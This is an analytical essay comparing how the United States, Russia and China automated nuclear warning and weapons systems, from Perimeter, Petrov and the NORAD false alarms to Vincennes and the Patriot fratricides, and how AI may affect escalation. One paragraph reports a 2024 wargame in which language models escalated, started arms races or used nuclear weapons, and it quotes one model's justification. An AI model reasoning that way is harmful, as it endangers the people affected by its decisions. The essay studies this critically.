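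If both careful review and impatience with review count as typically American, the tradition can't be used to predict either. Its defenders can still make the narrower claim that the habit of careful review persists despite political pressure, and the overdue update to Directive 3000.09 could test this. Hegseth has strong reasons to cut the senior review, so its survival would be good evidence for the claim. If he removes it, the test will be whether commanders still ask for the same checks when no rule requires them.

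## What did the three states do when they automated weapons and warning systems before?

Long before modern AI, all three states had to decide how far to trust machines. The Cold War cases are useful evidence because former officials have talked, archives have opened, and nobody made those choices with today's debate in mind. But there are few cases, and the machines involved followed fixed rules.

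### Theory first or technology first?

From the 1970s, guided weapons, sensors and computers let armies find and destroy distant targets with a few accurate shots. Soviet officers called this a military-technical revolution, and Americans later renamed it the revolution in military affairs. *The Culture of Military Innovation* (Adamsky, 2010) found that the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel changed their ideas about war in different ways in response to similar technology. Soviet theorists worked out a new "theory of victory" before their country had bought the weapons for it. Americans built the weapons for about a decade without rethinking war. Israel was the first of the three to use them in battle but the last to develop a theory.

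Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff until 1984, promoted a single complex that would join sensors, headquarters and long-range precision weapons. The Pentagon was meanwhile funding Assault Breaker, a programme to destroy Soviet tank columns far behind the front, which it treated as a solution to NATO's shortage of troops. In June 1982, Israel used drones and guided missiles to wreck Syria's air defences in Lebanon. A small Pentagon office that had studied the Soviet writings persuaded American officers that they were living through a revolution, but only in the early 1990s.

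Adamsky attributes the sequence mainly to "cognitive styles", the habits of thought that a society teaches. Soviet officers reasoned from the whole to the parts. They began with theoretical laws of war, forecast where technology would lead and deduced what forces they would need. Americans had little interest in history or grand theory, and they broke problems into pieces and gave each piece to engineers. Israeli officers admired improvisation and distrusted theorists.

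Other causes could have produced the same sequence. Soviet industry was weak in microelectronics, so Moscow could develop the theory of the revolution more easily than the weapons. Soviet officers also had an urgent reason to think about American precision weapons, since they would be the targets. And the General Staff employed many officers to forecast war, while the American services competed for money to build weapons.

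Farley (2010), in *Sunday Book Review*, raises the more basic objection that the three cases are not independent. Soviet theorists were reacting to American technology, and Americans later borrowed Soviet theory. The order of events may therefore partly reflect when each state learned of the others' work. Technical weakness best explains the Soviet failure to build the weapons. Culture is a more convincing explanation for the theory, because other armies that faced American technology from a position of weakness wrote nothing comparable, though few of them had as many professional theorists.

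### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack that would kill them before they could order a reply. At a 1972 exercise, officers told Leonid Brezhnev that an American strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, then asked him to press a button. He "trembled" and asked whether it was definitely an exercise, according to a general's recollection in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). The Archive is an American research institute that publishes declassified documents. By 1981, KGB head Yuri Andropov was telling his officers that their main task was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018).

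Perimeter was the engineers' answer to this fear. The fullest early account comes from Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, who interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system and checked key details with American officials. In Blair's account it works as follows:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a radio bunker part of the codes that unlock the missiles. This switches the system on.
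2. Devices at the bunker register whether contact with the General Staff has broken and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If both have happened, the apparatus composes a launch order, complete with codes, and transmits it to command rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. The command rockets launch themselves and broadcast the order as they fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes.
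5. The nuclear missiles fire without any action by their local crews.

On 13 November 1984 the Soviets tested the chain for sending a launch order, starting with the General Staff's first message. A command rocket fired from Kapustin Yar passed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

Accounts differ on what people do between the second and third steps. Blair describes a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest is automatic. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of David Hoffman's history of the period, says Soviet leaders had second thoughts about a fully automatic design and left the decision to three duty officers in a deep bunker. The journalist Nicholas Thompson's sources spoke of a single man with a launch button, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. People remain in the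 loop if Hoffman is right, but if the crew only works through a procedure, human control effectively ends once the General Staff has switched the system on.

In interviews reported in *The Dead Hand* (2009), some former Soviet officials doubted that Perimeter was reliable or ever fully deployed, but other evidence from those interviews suggests that it may have been fully automatic. Officials have confirmed little about the system. According to Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), the defence ministry dates it to 1986, and the commander of the missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. Claims that it runs on AI are unconfirmed. A retired Russian general quoted by Russian Defense Policy, a blog on the Russian military, said that Moscow had improved the system but that it could launch only the missiles that survived a first strike.

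Moscow kept Perimeter secret, even though a doomsday machine is supposed to deter an enemy. According to Thompson in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), the Soviets built it partly "to deter themselves". A leader who receives an uncertain warning of attack may fear that waiting means losing the chance to retaliate. With Perimeter, the leader can switch the system on and wait, and if the warning is false, no bombs explode and no missiles launch. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command, praised it for removing "unique responsibility from high politicians and the military" (Thompson, in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*).

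This is a serious argument for automation that would give people more time. But it rests on the recollections of insiders, who had reason to present their work as prudent. It also depends on the sensors never mistaking an accident combined with a communications failure for a war. Blair thought that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that a crisis would clearly increase it.

The United States shared this fear but responded by giving senior commanders the authority to retaliate in advance of any attack. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, they could order a nuclear strike in response if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Nearly the same conditions trigger Perimeter, but Moscow preferred to use a machine that only the General Staff could switch on.

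Fear of a surprise attack therefore best explains why the Soviet Union built Perimeter, and the Soviet habit of central control best explains its design. The case cannot show whether that habit came from Russian military tradition or from one-party rule. It fits the forecast that an autocracy will use automation to bypass subordinates but leave it to top leaders to authorize major force.

### Petrov and the Soviet warning satellites

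The designers of Soviet early warning also preferred algorithms to junior officers. According to Ryabikhin, who served in the Soviet air force, they first planned a visual channel in the satellite system so that an operator could help judge whether missiles were coming, but they later removed it. They argued that highly qualified specialists write the algorithm and constantly test and improve it, while an operator has less training and is subject to emotion. The system raised the threat level automatically. An operator could only report through a separate channel that the warning was automatic and argue for blocking it.

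On 26 September 1983 that system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellite control station south of Moscow. The screens showed one launch and then four more, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations with Washington were the worst they had been in years, because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard at the start of the month.

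Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, and they would have advised the leaders who could order a launch. He could not order a counterattack himself, although Hunt's *The Dead Hand*, a review of Hoffman's book, says he had ten minutes to decide whether to launch one. He told his superiors the alarm was false. In later interviews he explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also recalled that officers studying the satellite's images by eye saw nothing, so some form of visual check seems to have still been in use in 1983.

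Soviet investigators concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines. Engineers changed the software, and later satellites viewed the missile fields from other angles. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log.

Hunt writes that Petrov's decision "likely saved tens of millions of lives", which is hard to establish because ground radars and several layers of command stood between him and a launch. Petrov clearly used the kind of judgement that the designers had wanted to keep out. He weighed the report against what he knew about American strategy, which the engineers had not put in the algorithm. Ryabikhin concedes that designers cannot foresee every natural event or provocation and that the process is impossible without people.

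The alarm had a technical cause, but the design choice behind it is better evidence of culture, since it resembles the Soviet belief that command is a process experts can calculate. The designers' approach is compatible with Russian military writers' insistence that no machine can replace a commander, if the hierarchy trusts judgement at the top and distrusts it in the ranks. This reading is weakened by Ryabikhin's account being retrospective and giving no date for the removal of the visual channel.

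### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters under a mountain in Colorado, collected missile warnings. It passed them to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Satellites detected the heat of a launch, and radars then tracked the missile. An intercontinental missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine much less.

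Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported on the alarms to President Jimmy Carter in two memoranda. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) contains the first, which Brzezinski's military assistant forwarded with a cover note. The second is the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The table also draws on a Senate investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), and the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

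| Date | What the machine reported | Cause | Time and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | One submarine missile off Oregon | A radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit | Odom thought four or five minutes remained; senior officers conferred |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack, with over 200 missiles from submarines | A test scenario entered the live system | Officers rejected it in under six minutes; fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off |
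| 28 May 1980 | 2,020 missiles on one display and 9,000 on another | A failing component | It lasted six seconds; nobody acted |
| 3 June 1980 | Two submarine missiles, then 200, and later 2,020 others | The same component | Bomber crews started engines; the alert ended after 33 minutes |
| 6 June 1980 | 2,000 intercontinental missiles | The same component, during efforts to trace the fault | Bomber crews started engines; the alert ended after 17 minutes |

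In November, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. The June alarms were easier to doubt. The Senate investigators, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, found that the reported missile numbers followed no logical pattern, that different command posts were receiving reports of different attacks, and that the sensors had again detected nothing. NORAD's routine test message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty chip caused the June alarms by changing some of those zeros to twos.

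During the episode, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a telephone call at three in the morning and told him that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better, since the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and the November one in mid-morning.

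The government changed both machines and procedures. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the air force spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software. NORAD stopped using blank warnings as test messages, added a display of what it was sending to others, and required its commander to release every outgoing warning. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer was instructed to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors before alerting crews. But Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the November fault, so nobody knew whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. GAO (1985) told Congress that the warning system still used incompatible computers.

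Brown found the November alarm reassuring on the whole, because the design put "human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". By June he called the situation "very serious" and worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to nuclear war, but asked whether the same crews could have recognised a real attack amid stray data.

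According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals for faults in the whole organisation. If an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, nervous officers might have launched bombers. Sources also disagree about how US forces responded in November 1979. Kimball writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, while Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their readiness. Brown wrote within days of the event, but he had a reason to calm the president.

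American war plans were meanwhile moving towards faster decisions. By the autumn of 1979, they included a new option to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way. Odom objected in a memorandum (National Security Archive, 2019) that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to support it. Blair later argued that this option weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

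Brown's praise of human judgement contrasts sharply with the Soviet designers' distrust of operators, and it does not fit the view that Americans put their faith in machines. Yet Petrov and the American officers all rejected the alarms because the reported attack made no sense and other sensors did not confirm it. Unreliable technology best explains why the Americans kept people in charge of interpreting the warnings. Fear of surprise attack explains why SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines within two minutes on 3 June. Brown told Carter that SAC took this precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so that the bombers would survive if the attack was real. Culture helps explain only the difference between the Soviet and American designs.

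### The Vincennes and the Patriots

In the American alarms people corrected a machine's mistake, but on 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread a combat system that was working. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

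The navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the data tapes of the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civil air corridor and sending a civilian identification code, but the crew told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending and gaining speed. An operator had apparently picked up a military code from another aircraft, still on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and linked it to the airliner.

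The crew could check the aircraft's altitude readings and identification code, consult a printed airline timetable, and call the aircraft by radio. A sailor checked the timetable but overlooked the flight, which had left late. Warnings on military and civil distress frequencies brought no reply. The large display in front of the captain did not show altitude, so officers had to judge whether the aircraft was climbing from changing numbers on a small screen. The captain, who was also fighting a gun battle, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

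Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress had led the crew to fit the data to the attack they expected. He recommended showing altitude on the large displays. The navy started a research programme on decisions under stress. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, but it never admitted legal liability.

A person was in the loop at every stage of this disaster. Time pressure and a poor display explain it better than any American tradition. The captain's fear of attack also mattered, though it concerned only his own ship. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the navy had criticised the Stark's officers for failing to defend her.

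The Patriot air defence system failed in the opposite way during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when crews trusted the system although it was wrong. Patriot batteries protected troops from ballistic missiles, which can arrive within minutes of detection, so the system could identify and engage targets automatically while its crew supervised. The Pentagon's current rules on autonomous weapons still exempt such defences from a senior review.

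On 23 March a battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile. The crew could check for a friendly identification signal, but none came, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not easily consult the wider air defence network. The British board of inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen.

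Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April another Patriot computer showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because nearby radars were interfering with one another. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution. The new safeguard depended on everyone remembering which mode the system was in. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and its missiles killed the American pilot of an F/A-18.

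A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile, even a classifier that rarely errs will endanger many friendly pilots. The task force wanted better identification, better links between batteries and more control by operators.

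Technical need explains the automatic mode, because a crew that deliberates over each ballistic missile may lose the chance to stop it. American faith in engineering may plausibly explain the training, but crews of any nationality might have learned the same trust. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, describes over-trust in machines as a general human tendency that grows under time pressure, ambiguity and stress in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

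### China's separate warheads

China guarded against unauthorised or mistaken launch differently, by storing its warheads apart from its missiles for most of the period since its first nuclear test in 1964. According to a 2010 study by Mark Stokes for the Project 2049 Institute, an American research group, a dedicated organisation held most of the warheads in a central complex in the Qinling mountains of Shaanxi province and sent small numbers to the regional missile bases. To fire, troops would have needed an order from the Central Military Commission, a warhead from storage and, for the older missiles, time to load liquid fuel.

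Therefore, neither a missile brigade nor a faulty computer could start a nuclear war by itself, but retaliation would be slow. Chinese leaders accepted this because they thought a small force that could survive an attack and strike back later was enough to deter an attack. China also promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

This fits Mao's rule that the Party must command the gun. Beijing also had practical reasons for caution. In October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, Defence Minister Lin Biao put the armed forces on alert, apparently before Mao had approved the order. A leader who had seen that would want physical control over warheads, regardless of his country's strategic culture.

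China also had few missiles, they were slow to fuel, and for decades it had no early-warning satellites. Keeping warheads mounted on the missiles would therefore not have let it launch much faster, and an automatic launch system would have had almost no data to act on.

Fear of surprise attack is the weakest explanation for China's choice. China had good reason to fear one in 1969, when Soviet officials hinted at a strike on its nuclear sites. It responded by hiding its forces, many of them in tunnels and caves, whereas Moscow later built Perimeter and Washington gave authority to generals. Political control and technical weakness together explain the choice best, but their effects cannot be separated using the historical record. Solid-fuel missiles and warning satellites now remove much of the technical reason for storing warheads separately, so whether China keeps doing so will be a better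 test of the political explanation.

The Chinese record on automation failures is too thin to support any comparison. China had command automation projects from the 1970s, but it has no known equivalent of Petrov's interviews, the Senate investigation or the inquiries into the Vincennes and the Patriots. When 70 men died aboard a Chinese submarine in 2003, state media blamed a mechanical fault and the leadership dismissed the navy's commander, but the public never received a full technical explanation. The absence of known Chinese false alarms could mean that storing warheads apart from missiles and adopting automation late kept the country safe, but it could equally mean that China had little warning equipment to fail or that the failures remain secret.

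## Do the three expect AI to make escalation and nuclear war more likely?

Experts in all three countries worry that AI could help start a nuclear war. They disagree more about how a crisis escalates and whether anyone could then stop it. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) distinguishes three kinds of escalation. It is deliberate when a leader knowingly crosses a threshold, accidental when it results from a malfunction or another unplanned event, and inadvertent when one side acts on purpose but does not expect the other to see the act as escalation. Strategic culture should matter most for inadvertent escalation, which depends on what each side believes, whereas a faulty chip can cause an accident in any country.

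### Beliefs about how wars grow

American theorists of the 1960s thought of escalation as a series of steps. Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) described a ladder of 44 rungs, from a political quarrel up to an all-out "spasm" of nuclear strikes. A leader could stop on any rung, signal resolve or restraint, and wait for a response. Thomas Schelling was less confident that leaders could control escalation. He argued that some threats work because both sides might lose control and end up in a nuclear war that neither would choose. AI would help a leader choose the next step by providing better information about the enemy, but it would also speed up the fighting and leave less time for signals.

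Russian officials use "strategic deterrence" more broadly. The Russian word, *sderzhivanie*, means restraining or holding back. Dmitry Adamsky's *The Russian Way of Deterrence*, which Zatsepina quotes, says it conveys "concentrated effort, proactive endeavor, and preemptive action", whereas the English word centres on fear. A Russian planner can therefore treat a nuclear exercise, a cyber attack, a conventional missile strike and a campaign to frighten foreign voters as parts of one effort that continues in peace and war. The idea entered Russia's military doctrine in 2010, and later documents added precision weapons, information operations and outer space. The 2024 statement of nuclear policy aims to keep an enemy uncertain about the "scale, time and place" of retaliation.

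Zatsepina contrasts this with a Western preference for transparency and mutual vulnerability, which is too generous to the West. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and NATO has never specified exactly when it would use nuclear weapons. The threats Schelling described also depend on uncertainty. The clearer difference is that Russian doctrine combines nuclear, conventional and informational pressure in a single concept, while American theory usually treats the first use of a nuclear weapon as a break with everything before it.

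For *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel interviewed Chinese strategists and studied Chinese publications. They found that the strategists were confident a war with the United States would not become nuclear, but had little faith that anyone could limit a nuclear war once it had begun. American experts worried more about sliding into nuclear use, yet were more confident that it could stay limited. This combination is dangerous because Beijing might take risks in a conventional war, expecting it to stay conventional, and Washington might use a few nuclear weapons, expecting to be able to stop.

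The Chinese confidence resembles the maxim Johnston described, that enough preparation prevents catastrophe. But Cunningham and Fravel attribute it mainly to the separation of China's nuclear and conventional forces, biases within its strategic organisations, and its access to other means of pressure, such as cyber weapons and conventional missiles. They wrote before China's new missile silos became publicly known, so Chinese views may have changed along with the arsenal.

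### Would robots make a war easier to stop?

Pang Hongliang of the National Defence University argues that robotic forces lower the threshold for war but make escalation easier to control. Both effects can follow from losing machines instead of people. A government that risks no pilots has less reason to avoid a clash. Afterwards, there are no funerals or prisoners and there is less public anger, so it can more easily choose not to retaliate.

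A clash between Iran and the United States fits both halves of the argument. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian commander said his forces could also have hit a nearby American aircraft with 35 people aboard but chose not to. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he thought was disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

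Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the second half of the argument in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He put national security professionals through otherwise identical crises in which the enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who lost a drone responded with more restraint. This supports Pang but also suggests the restraint has little to do with Chinese culture, since the Chinese theorist's prediction held in games run by an American researcher.

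Even if Pang is right on both points, the overall risk of war could rise. If robots make clashes three times as common and halve the chance that each clash grows into a war, the risk goes up by about half. Nobody knows the real figures. Pang's argument also depends on the loss of a machine being only a material loss. An underwater drone that follows a missile submarine has no crew, but the submarine's owner could treat the drone as part of an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

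### The fear of a disarming strike

Russian writers worry that AI could help an enemy destroy Russia's nuclear forces before they could be used. Much of Russia's ability to retaliate depends on mobile missiles on trucks and submarines. Suppose a missile truck can travel at 40 kilometres an hour and satellites photograph its area once an hour. By the next picture, it could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres. If AI combined images from many satellites and cut the gap to five minutes, the search area would shrink by a factor of 144, to about 35 square kilometres. Roads, forests, decoys and cloud would change these numbers, but faster searching would still greatly help the attacker.

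A disarming strike would still be very hard, because the attacker has to find almost every launcher. If Russia had 100 launchers and the attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each one, an average of five would survive, and the chance of finding all of them would be below 1 per cent. Missile defences might stop the missiles from a few surviving launchers, which is one reason Moscow objects to such defences. A Russian planner also can't assume that the chances of finding each launcher are independent, since one flaw in the camouflage could expose them all.

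The fear also includes weapons much smaller than missiles. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) reports concern in Russian publications that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or command posts. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used small drones hidden in trucks to hit bombers, some of them part of Russia's nuclear force, at several Russian air bases. Russia responded with conventional attacks on Ukraine and did not use nuclear weapons. But the same attack by the United States would look far more threatening, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not follow up with a disarming strike.

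Some researchers in China and the United States share this Russian fear. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing who think that better tracking of mobile launchers would eventually threaten China's and Russia's ability to retaliate. It also cites a 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which warned that AI and new sensors could expose American submarines and recommended putting some missiles on trucks. A British parliamentary committee had a similar worry. Any state that relies on hiding its weapons has reason to fear better ways of finding them, so vulnerability explains the fear better than tradition does. Tradition may help explain why Russian writers give it so much weight, since Russian military thought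 has long dwelt on surprise attack.

### How quickly could each state launch?

A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground can build more of them, move them around, or prepare to launch them before the enemy's warheads arrive. The last option, called launch on warning, protects the missiles but leaves only minutes to check the warning.

The United States keeps this option for its land-based missiles. Su and colleagues note that American officials usually call it "launch under attack" and base it on several independent sensors. They find the name misleading because the missiles would leave before any enemy warhead exploded. Outside analysts use both terms for Russia's posture. American officials believe that China may be moving toward a similar posture, and cite its new silos as evidence. Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese missile officer, has said that China can retaliate before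 an enemy's nuclear weapons land. If so, China has already moved well away from its old practice of storing warheads apart from missiles. But his remark is not official policy, and the American assessment comes from a rival of China.

If all three states end up with similar postures, that will count against strategic culture as an explanation. China would have abandoned its tradition of delayed retaliation as soon as it had the sensors and missiles to retaliate faster, and as its fear of American technology grew.

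AI can sort sensor data faster than people can. This could give leaders extra minutes, or their officers could use up those minutes by planning for an even faster launch. AI can also report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Lora Saalman, one of Su's co-authors, argued in 2018 that Chinese planners worry especially about false negatives, such as failing to notice a stealthy precision strike. Planners with that worry would want a more sensitive system, which usually means more false alarms.

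The public record shows little AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems so far. Su and colleagues found no direct link between AI and the states' early-warning programmes, though several states have explored one. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He also quoted General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". The two statements are compatible only if AI that prepares information for commanders is not part of nuclear command. This distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. Shanahan warns that AI in ordinary intelligence systems could shape what leaders believe in a nuclear crisis without their knowing it.

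### One alarm, three readings

Beliefs could affect a decision even if every state used the same machine. Suppose an AI warning tool detects 99 per cent of real attacks and, when there is no attack, gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks. An officer still can't conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real without judging how likely an attack was to begin with.

Suppose that in a serious crisis the officer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that any one check coincides with a real attack. Out of a million checks, 1,000 would involve real attacks, and the tool would catch 990 of them. The other 999,000 checks would produce 999 false alarms, so fewer than half of the 1,989 alarms would be real. The table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs and shows how the results change if a second, fully independent system with the same error rates reports nothing.

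| Officer's belief before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real | Chance if a second system reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000: an ordinary week | About 0.1% | About 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000: a serious crisis | About 50% | About 1% |
| 1 in 100: a crisis in which the enemy seems ready to disarm us | About 91% | About 9% |

Strategic culture could affect where an officer starts in the first column. A Russian officer who sees cyber attacks, hostile broadcasts and conventional strikes as one campaign might already believe that a disarming attack is under way, and so start from the bottom row. The same officer might also suspect a trick. Russian military theory includes "reflexive control", which means feeding an opponent information that leads him to choose what you want, and an enemy's AI would be an obvious place to feed it. These two ways of thinking favor opposite conclusions,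 so we can't tell from the tradition alone what the officer would do.

A Chinese officer confident that the war will stay conventional would start out thinking a nuclear attack less likely, and might dismiss a real one. But once convinced that the attack was real, that officer would see little point in a small, measured reply. An American officer would probably look for confirmation from a second sensor, as the procedures require, and then consider the size of the attack. If there were only two missiles, an officer trained on Kahn's escalation ladder might read them as a signal and recommend a limited response.

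These readings are inferences from the doctrines, and nobody has measured the starting beliefs. Whether there is a crisis may also matter more than a country's tradition. In the table, moving from an ordinary week to a serious crisis multiplies the first estimate by 1,000, while the extra fear of a disarming strike multiplies it by only 10. Two officers from different countries in the same crisis could well have first estimates closer to each other's than to those of their own colleagues in an ordinary week.

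The second column of percentages shows why independent sensors are valuable. Even the most fearful officer's estimate falls from 91 to 9 per cent when the second system gives no warning. But two AI tools trained on the same data could make the same mistake, and the second would then add much less.

### Do different ideas about deterrence make AI less predictable?

Zatsepina argues that the three states do expect AI to make escalation and nuclear war more likely. In her account, each state will design and use AI according to its own idea of deterrence, and the tools will produce wrong assessments of an opponent with a different one. The tools' speed and opacity make these errors harder to catch, and a machine's recommendation may look more objective than a colleague's opinion.

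She gives an example of a misreading that could get into such a tool. Western analysts often assume that Russia built its smaller nuclear weapons to exploit a "yield gap", in which Washington would have only larger weapons to answer with and would have to choose between overreacting and giving in. Michael Kofman and Anya Fink found no such reasoning in Russian doctrine. They concluded that Moscow wants flexibility in a regional war and expects the United States to hold back because its interests there are limited. If engineers built the yield-gap theory into a warning tool, it might report the movement of short-range missiles as preparation for blackmail when Russian commanders meant something else.

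The example shows that people already misread Russian doctrine without AI, but not that AI makes the problem worse. Zatsepina acknowledges this limit. She closely reads doctrine and leaders' statements, and makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. Supporting her argument would require comparing pairs of states that share an idea of deterrence with pairs that do not, both with and without AI.

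Zatsepina cites a 2024 experiment in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play the governments of eight imaginary countries. The models tended to escalate, and some started arms races or used nuclear weapons. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) quotes one model's explanation for moving towards nuclear war: "I just want to have peace in the world". But in each run the same model played all eight countries, so escalation did not require different deterrence traditions. This weakens the link Zatsepina draws between the two. The models are also several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to how current ones would behave.

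Shared technology could reduce the differences between traditions. Russian developers already use foreign language models, though nobody has reported such models in Russia's nuclear systems. Two headquarters using related models might get more similar advice than their officers would give. More accurate warning tools would also reduce the differences. If the tool in the example raised a false alarm only once in 100,000 checks, the officers' different starting beliefs would hardly matter, because the officer in the middle row would be 99 per cent sure that an alarm was real and the most fearful officer 99.9 per cent sure.

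But nobody could show that a tool was that accurate, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from and there have been few nuclear crises. Engineers would have to train and test the tool on simulations, and the people who build those simulations must decide how an enemy behaves. The training data would then carry their ideas about deterrence into the tool. Zatsepina's argument is strongest here, since a commander would find such assumptions hard to notice.

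A direct test would give officers from the three countries the same crisis, some with an AI adviser and some without, and compare their choices. Lin-Greenberg's games varied the aircraft but not the players' nationality. The closest cross-national experiment is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from an AI or a human adviser. Participants' experience with AI strongly affected how much they trusted it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those with the least tended to distrust it. But the participants were members of the public doing a simple task, not officers judging a nuclear alarm. The claim that national traditions lead to different decisions when AI is used in a nuclear crisis therefore rests more on doctrine and interviews than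 on experiments.

Russian policy creates another problem for the theory. If Moscow deliberately keeps its thresholds vague because it finds the uncertainty useful, better mutual understanding would not remove that uncertainty. A Western tool that gave an uncertain answer about Russian intentions would then be correct.

### Promises that people will decide

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to keeping people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" appears to cover the warnings and analysis that reach a president. But Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. Similar wording appeared in the first version of the American declaration on military AI in 2023, but the final version left it out.

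On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was China's clearest commitment on the subject and the first it shared with the United States. The commitment isn't binding, and it covers less than the 2022 promise because it mentions only the decision itself. A president who ordered a launch because of a false alarm from an AI tool would not have broken it. Shanahan doubted in 2025 whether later administrations would follow through on it.

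Russia had issued no comparable statement by February 2025, according to Saltini, although Russian experts broadly agree that people should decide. In 2021 researchers at a defence ministry centre wrote that AI should "definitely" support decisions on the use of nuclear forces, but that officials should keep the final say. Zatsepina reports that Russian experts still debate whether to automate parts of early warning and nuclear command. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged Russia and China to match the American position. Moscow may have stayed silent because it did not want to make a promise that Washington had asked for, or because it wanted to keep an enemy guessing, so its silence does not show that it plans to let a machine launch missiles.

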